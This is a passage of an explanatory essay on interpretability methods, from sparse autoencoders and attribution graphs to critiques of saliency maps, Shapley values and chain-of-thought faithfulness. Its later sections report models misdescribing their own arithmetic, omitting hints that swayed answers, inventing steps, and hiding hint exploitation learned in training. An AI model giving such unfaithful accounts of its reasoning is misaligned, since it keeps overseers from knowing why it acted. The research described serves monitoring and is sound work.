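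Patching one part at a time also generally can't show whether that part's effect would stay the same if another part changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, recommend testing this by changing two parts together. When they did so in a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name, the effect they measured changed by a median of 2.62 per cent of its typical size. The problem may therefore be small, at least in that circuit.

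### Superposition

Patching can locate information, but researchers still have to work out what the values at that location mean. This is easy in network A, where h2 is the debt, but harder in a large language model, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

A common explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent more features than they have units. A *feature* is a pattern in a network's internal values that stands for some property of the input. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, or mix of units, and the directions overlap slightly.

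Two units can store three features in this way. For example, the directions for cats, law and rain could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two stored values by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU.

| Topics in the text | Stored values | Cats | Law | Rain |
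|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cats, law and rain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one topic, the reading is perfect, because ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two. With two topics, the right features appear at half strength, and with all three, everything cancels out. The arrangement works well only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most sentences mention very few of the things a model can represent. The arrangement also makes single units hard to interpret. The first unit, for example, has no simple meaning because it is positive for cats and negative for both law and rain.

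*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks, whose features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The paper called it "very unclear" how far this applies to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off as the table, in which the network suppresses interference but also shrinks the values. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

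### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions instead of studying single units. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites internal values as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. It has two layers. The first calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature, using ReLU so that no strength is negative. The second multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results (plus a constant) to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original values x. Training minimises the average of

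|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

Here |dᵢ| is the length of a direction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many or strong features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The second term matters because the same values can be described in many ways. In the triangle, (1, 0) equals one unit of cats, but it also equals two units of cats plus one of law and one of rain, since the extra amounts cancel out. Both descriptions reconstruct the values perfectly. Because the directions have length 1, the penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

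In an early test described by Rabiza, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator, who didn't know which were features and which were units, found the features much easier to interpret.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The researchers trained three autoencoders on values computed halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers changed the strength of a feature inside the model, the model's output often changed in a way that fitted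 their interpretation of that feature.

The autoencoders left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the internal values unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computation faithfully.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that imperfectly imitates the model being explained, and Rudin criticises surrogates for this. Unlike LIME's formula, it imitates the original model's internal values instead of its outputs, so researchers can test explanations based on it by changing those values in the original model.

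### How a language model finds the capital of Texas

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied these interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The method has four main steps.

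1. Train a "replacement model" in which features do the work of the original units. The researchers used 30 million features across all layers.
2. For the chosen prompt, add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the two models, and copy the original's attention patterns. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much is missing.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and remove those that matter little.
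4. Group features with related meanings by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have identified the state. The graph contained both routes. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote the answer "Austin".

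The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original.

| Change inside the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, features for naming a capital hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
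| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The last experiment is the most informative because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, substituting the California features would not have produced California's capital.

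A post hoc method could not have found this. LIME would probably list "Dallas" and "capital" as the important words, but it could not list "Texas", which isn't in the prompt. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt wouldn't show whether the model identifies the state first, because a model that had memorised both answers would also say "Sacramento".

The same paper covers topics from addition to poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing the features for planned words at the line break altered the final word of the second line, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

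Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result shows that the model used an intermediate step on this prompt, but not how often it works that way.

### The Jacobian lens

Making an attribution graph takes considerable work for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*. It translates the internal values at any layer into a list of words that those values make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

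To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the values at a given layer would affect the values at the final layer. They averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts. The averages form a table of numbers, J, for each layer. (Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian.) For the internal values h at one position, the readout is

word probabilities = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

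The table J converts the values into their likely effect on the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result. U is the model's last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, so it relies on a direction meaning the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which is often not the case for early layers.

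Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's internal values and changed nothing else, the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken intermediate concept with another of the same kind. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer, and that the effect did not arise simply because the "ant" direction contains a bit of "6".

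A further experiment tested whether different questions draw on the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries. It worked badly for number words, mostly because the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

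Some of the most useful evidence comes from swaps that changed nothing. When the model read a Spanish passage and then named a famous author who wrote in that language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the same swap. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so finding a concept inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it for a given task. The study of AlphaZero's chess concepts faced the same problem, and changing the values, as these swaps do, is one way to resolve it.

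The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the directions it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the internal values. Even so, removing the strongest of these directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, though it barely affected judgements of whether a text was positive or negative.

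*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the lens identifies variables but not the algorithm that computes them. For example, it shows that "spider" is present but not how the model derived it from "spins webs". *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better than the new lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are much smaller and older than the Claude models, which may explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to use the new lens everywhere.

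### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a network from becoming tangled during training, whereas the other methods in this section try to untangle it afterwards. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

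The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit worked with the rest of the model frozen, and removing only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

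Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, rather than counting them as a programmer would. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than a single bracket gives in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed. These results are good evidence for Kästner and Crook's claim that knowing how the parts work helps people foresee failures, although the task is very simple.

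Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Rudin's finding that readable models lose little or no accuracy on tables of criminal records or loan data does not carry over to sparse language models. Gao and colleagues think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best language models, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Manually interpreting each of the three circuits they studied took about a day.

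Others have since examined the surviving weights one by one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of them have a meaning people can identify, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task, and the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

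## Do explanations match what the network computed?

Critics and defenders of post hoc explanation disagree first about *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* takes the harshest view, that a second model offered as an explanation is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown", and gives much the same reason as Rudin. Since 2018, researchers have run tests that reduce this uncertainty.

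An explanation can be wrong about how a network's output depends on its input. It can also be right about that but wrong about the steps in between, as LIME's zero weight for debt is for network A. Most tests of post hoc methods detect only the first kind of error, so a method can do well on them and still describe the wrong calculation.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and drew a new map of the same picture after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically.

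Guided Backpropagation failed this test because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. It is a version of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU unit. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions of a picture using one of the network's later layers.

Two other methods, gradient times input and *integrated gradients*, were harder to judge. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, both methods still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, although which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it had become random. The multiplication explains much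 of why the outline remained. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero, so their product is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape stands out.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and needs no training. A viewer may find such a map convincing only because it matches the object they can see in the picture.

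Defenders can reply that the fault lies with particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified reacted to scrambled weights, including a version of Shapley values designed for neural networks. But passing this test only shows that a method responds to the weights in some way. The gradient would pass on the loan networks, because random weights would change it, even though it doesn't distinguish A from B.

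### An impossibility theorem for Shapley values

A method can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties that many people find attractive. *Completeness*, familiar from Shapley's theorem, means that the shares add up to the score minus the baseline score. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get on its own. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

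Suppose three lenders score people only on their number of missed payments, x. Each uses a small ReLU network, and the baseline is an applicant with no missed payments. For someone with three missed payments, completeness requires the share assigned to x to equal the score at 3 minus the score at 0.

| Score | At x = 0 | At x = 3 | Share of x | Effect of one fewer missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
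| x | 0 | 3 | 3 | falls to 2 |
| 2x up to x = 2, then 6 − x | 0 | 3 | 3 | rises to 4 |
| the larger of x and 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | falls to 2 |

The first two lenders would report the same share, but correcting a misfiled payment would help the applicant at one lender and hurt her at the other. The first and third networks give identical scores to everyone with two or more missed payments, yet the shares reported for them differ.

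According to the theorem, such pairs exist for any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart, such as a score that rises with an input and one that falls. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its real value, and that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in a given way nearby and differently further off. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this last condition. Any rule for guessing the behaviour from the share then satisfies

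specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule correctly identifies the first behaviour, across all models that have it. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second behaviour. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule is guaranteed to do better.

This result covers the worst case, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well explanation methods predicted whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. To find the true answers, they ran the network on copies of each example with one input shifted. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as chance in almost all the experiments. LIME,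 plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, with each pixel treated as an input, every method was close to chance.

A positive Shapley value doesn't mean that an applicant should lower that input, and a value near zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had made no difference to the result.

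Defenders could call this misuse, since Shapley values divide up a score and were never designed to predict the effect of a small change. The paper partly supports this reply by proving that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes, and that someone who can run the model many times can answer such questions directly. About 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too steeply. So the theorem leaves post hoc study of a model possible, but it gives a strong reason not to treat popular results such as Shapley values as advice about what to change.

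The theorist Ulrike Luxburg argued in a 2023 talk, which Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog, that Shapley values can describe a model exactly if it only adds up separate effects, but people least need help understanding such models. In a deep network the inputs interact, and a single number per input averages over a vast number of interactions. This averaging is why debt received half a point at (3, 1) in the loan network, although no small change in debt would matter there.

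### How often methods disagree

The methods disagreed about one applicant in the loan example, and they also disagree on real data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described bankruptcy counting towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

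The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. They used rank correlation to measure how similarly two methods ordered the inputs, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. For images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being ranked. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they ranked whole patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

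A credit-risk audit from August 2026, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, similarly found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, whether the borrower owns a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. If a lender used the top four inputs from these overall rankings as the reasons in its refusal letters, home ownership would appear under LIME but not under SHAP.

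Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences to choices such as the baseline and how to generate the altered inputs, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. The checklist would help an expert reader a good deal, but it would help less with current practice. In Krishna and colleagues' survey, 86 per cent of answers about resolving disagreements described either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an inability to resolve them.

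Being able to choose among explanations is also a problem when the person giving the explanation has something to hide. Luxburg argued that with so many methods and settings available, a company can easily find an explanation that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what matters. A company can also build a model whose explanations hide the input the model relies on.

### Criteria for robust explanations

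One response to the ground-truth problem is to look for signs of reliability that don't require a known correct explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* borrows an idea from experimental science, in which a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. The paper proposes that different methods with the same goal should give matching explanations of the same case, and different explanations of cases that really differ. Each method should first meet the same standard on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and distinct ones for distinct cases.

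Explanations need to be distinct because two methods can give matching results for bad reasons. If both outlined the bird in every photograph, their results would match perfectly, even on a scrambled network. Guided Backpropagation fails the standard's requirement for distinct explanations, and so do the nearly identical maps that Rudin showed for a husky and a flute.

Newer studies apply parts of this idea. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME explanations change when a model receives age in a coarser form. It first reruns each method on the same case with different random seeds, then counts a change seen with the coarser ages as large only if it exceeds 95 per cent of the changes between these reruns. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, and disagreement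 as a reason for an analyst to look more closely. The paper notes, however, that agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct.

An explanation could be perfectly robust in this sense and still not match the calculation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* suggests comparing models mainly by their outputs, though it allows that architectural details may sometimes be needed. Loan networks A and B count as the same model when compared by their outputs, so a method would do better on the criteria if it explained them identically. That is reasonable if the explanation is only about how the score depends on the applicant's figures.

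### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Counterfactual explanations avoid many of these problems because they are easy to check. They raise a different puzzle. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it with high confidence. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that researchers find both by solving the same problem. Given an input x that a network f puts in class y, they look for the x′ that has

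the smallest distance d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a different class

The search might return "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" when applied to a loan decision. The same search can take a photograph and return an almost identical one that the network labels absurdly. People accept the loan result as an explanation but regard the photograph as evidence that the network is broken.

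Wachter and her colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, knew that these resemble adversarial examples and offered two ways to tell them apart. First, they argued that work on adversarial examples uses unsuitable measures of distance, which spread tiny changes over many inputs instead of concentrating them in a few. Browne and Swift reply that researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and the result explained nothing. Second, Wachter and her colleagues argued that the altered images don't belong to the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

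Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. People understand income and may consider it a good or bad reason for a decision, but the redness of one pixel isn't a reason for anything. They conclude that counterfactuals could explain an image classifier only if researchers found meaningful quantities in its hidden layers. Their invented example is "if hidden neuron 41435, which responds to hubcaps, had been more active, the network would have labelled the picture a car".

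In 2020 they thought it was unclear whether such quantities existed in general. Some later experiments on internal features have almost exactly this form, such as swapping Texas features for California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The argument also shows that faithfulness isn't enough. An adversarial example is a true statement about how the network responds to an input, and it may be the most important thing a safety tester learns, but it doesn't explain why the network gave its original answer.

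### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models can also explain themselves in words, without a separate explanation method. These explanations are easy to read and often sound right. Researchers who can trace part of a model's calculation can compare it with the model's explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and used an attribution graph to see how it arrived at 95. The graph showed two paths working in parallel.

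1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. The model combined them. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This method, which schools teach, gives the right result, but the graph showed a different one.

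The mismatch probably comes from training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums by itself. This process doesn't require the model's explanation to match its computation. The explanation resembles a surrogate in post hoc methods, because it describes a different procedure with the same output.

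The graph is also indirect evidence because it comes from a replacement model, but an experiment on the original model supports part of it. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. It proposes that the models add by manipulating these helices, which isn't the school method either.

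### Whether written reasoning mentions the hint

The model explained its sum after answering, but many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text can affect the answer, because the model reads it back as it continues. If AI companies could trust the chain of thought, they would have an easy way to check why a model did something.

Researchers test whether a model's written explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint. The hint must have influenced those answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it. In one version, from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the prompt shows solved questions with a black square beside each right option, then a new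 question with a square beside an option that may be wrong. Among models not trained to reason at length, the best mentioned the square in 3 per cent of cases. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 17, 25 and 35 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a larger experiment by Chen and colleagues from 2025, which used six types of hint. When a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it.

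Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. The models answered 498 questions, with the same six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. Training method and model family predicted acknowledgement rates better than model size did.

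These rates are higher than many earlier ones, but scoring may explain part of any difference. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

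Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justifying each answer with different reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Mentioning the hint doesn't mean that a model has fully described its calculation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites two other researchers' remark that existing tests of this kind can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works internally. Like LIME, these tests compare outputs for altered inputs. They can expose an omission, but they couldn't have revealed the two paths the model used to add 36 and 59.

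### When a task can't be done without writing

Defenders of written reasoning argue that hint tests make it look worse than it is. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so its written reasoning can easily omit the hint. Long calculations are different because each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can complete before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down some intermediate results and read them back, and people can read them too.

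Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, much as other researchers ablate a unit. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Where damaging the text changed the answer, the text was part of the calculation, unlike a LIME formula or a saliency map.

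But a hard task doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. The defenders' argument therefore applies best when a model correctly solves a long problem and nothing in the prompt suggests the answer. Even then, other experiments Young cites show that models can encode reasoning in text in ways people can't decipher.

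For some purposes, a chain of thought need not match the whole computation. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue in a 2025 post cited by *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". According to Young, Baker and colleagues take a similar view and distinguish a perfect record of the computation from text that gives useful signs of dangerous behaviour. Someone watching for a model that plans to cheat on a long task needs only the plan to appear in the text. But Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them and mentioned doing so in the text less than 2 per cent of the time.

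## Is an analysis of circuits also an abstraction?

Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Claude misdescribed its own arithmetic by comparing its explanation with an attribution graph. But the graph leaves out most of what the network does, and it comes from a replacement model. Critics of post hoc explanation make much the same complaints about LIME. If a circuit diagram is also a simplified stand-in, its supporters need a way to show that it accurately describes the network's calculation. The theory of causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to provide one.

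### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that amounts to

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change someone makes inside the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. "Run" stands for all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is, so researchers usually also assign a separate group of units to each variable.

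A plausible algorithm for loan network A has two steps:

1. Find the excess, the amount by which missed payments exceed debt (zero if they don't).
2. Add the excess to the debt to get the score.

To test it, a researcher predicts the result of an activation patch. For an applicant at (5, 2), the excess is 3. If the algorithm runs on the applicant at (3, 1) but uses that excess in the second step, the score is 3 + 1 = 4. The researcher then copies hidden units from the run on (5, 2) into the run on (3, 1).

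| Units copied | Score after copying | Score from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| h1 in network A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| g1 in network B | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 |
| g2 in network B | 0 + 5 = 5 | 4 |
| g1 and g2 in network B | 0 + 5 = 5 | 4 |

In A, the scores match for every pair of applicants, because h1 always equals the excess and h2 always equals the debt. No method of copying could work in B, because the values of its hidden units don't determine the excess. They are 0 and 3 for an applicant at (3, 1), whose excess is 2, and also for one at (3, 2), whose excess is 1. With larger networks, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of matches.

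The algorithm is an abstraction even when it passes. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that compares objects. One unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and another computes ReLU(x2 − x1), so their values are equal only if the two inputs are the same. The algorithm replaces these units with a single yes-or-no variable, which drops the size of the difference, and nothing in it corresponds to the network's second hidden layer.

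That network was designed by hand, but the paper also describes a trained one that decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Psychologists had proposed an algorithm for this task that judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. Researchers could not find these judgements in any set of units, but they found them after rotating the hidden layer's values, which means reading the values along new directions that each mix several units. A program called distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by trial and adjustment, much as training finds weights.

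### A theorem that matches any network to any algorithm

Rotation is a fairly simple way to translate a network's values, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. Network B meets four of the five.

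| Assumption | Network B |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends | Holds if the lender records debts to the cent |
| Different inputs produce different values in every layer | Fails, since (3, 1) and (3, 2) both give 0 and 3 |
| Every layer can take values that lead to any given output | Holds |
| The network has a unit for each step of the algorithm, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer | Holds, with two hidden units for one intermediate step |
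| The network does the task correctly | Holds |

The second assumption matters because the translation in the proof works much like a lookup table. If every input produces different hidden values in a layer, the translation can identify the input from those values and assign whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. When a researcher changes the algorithm's value, the translation converts the result back into a combination of hidden values that never occurs in ordinary runs and that produces the required output. An unused combination always exists because a countable set of inputs uses only a tiny part of the possible real numbers.

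Network A fails the second assumption too, because it gives applicants at (1, 3) and (2, 3) the same hidden values, 0 and 3. The algorithm above still works, since it needs only the debt and the excess, which is zero for both applicants. But the shared values rule out B's algorithm, which adds to the missed payments the amount by which debt exceeds them. That amount is 2 for the first applicant and 1 for the second. Each toy network therefore excludes the other's algorithm only because it discards information. Large language models probably don't exclude algorithms this way, because Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

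They also looked for such translations in practice, using a separate network as the translation. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a complicated translation, the algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100 per cent of tests. It also matched a model with 410 million weights almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear translations, which use just weighted sums, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

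The choice of translation also affected where researchers would locate a step. In the task of comparing two pairs, linear translations matched the third layer much worse than the earlier layers, which suggests that the judgements are mainly in those earlier layers. With complicated translations, this difference between layers disappeared.

Sutter and colleagues concluded that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information. Researchers who allow any translation can find whatever they look for, but if they allow only linear ones, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way.

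### A perfect match through an idle unit

Limiting researchers to linear translations doesn't entirely solve the problem. Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit to B, g3 = ReLU(x2), which stores the debt but has no connection to the output. The score is still g1 + g2, so B behaves exactly as before. But a researcher can now define a candidate for the excess as

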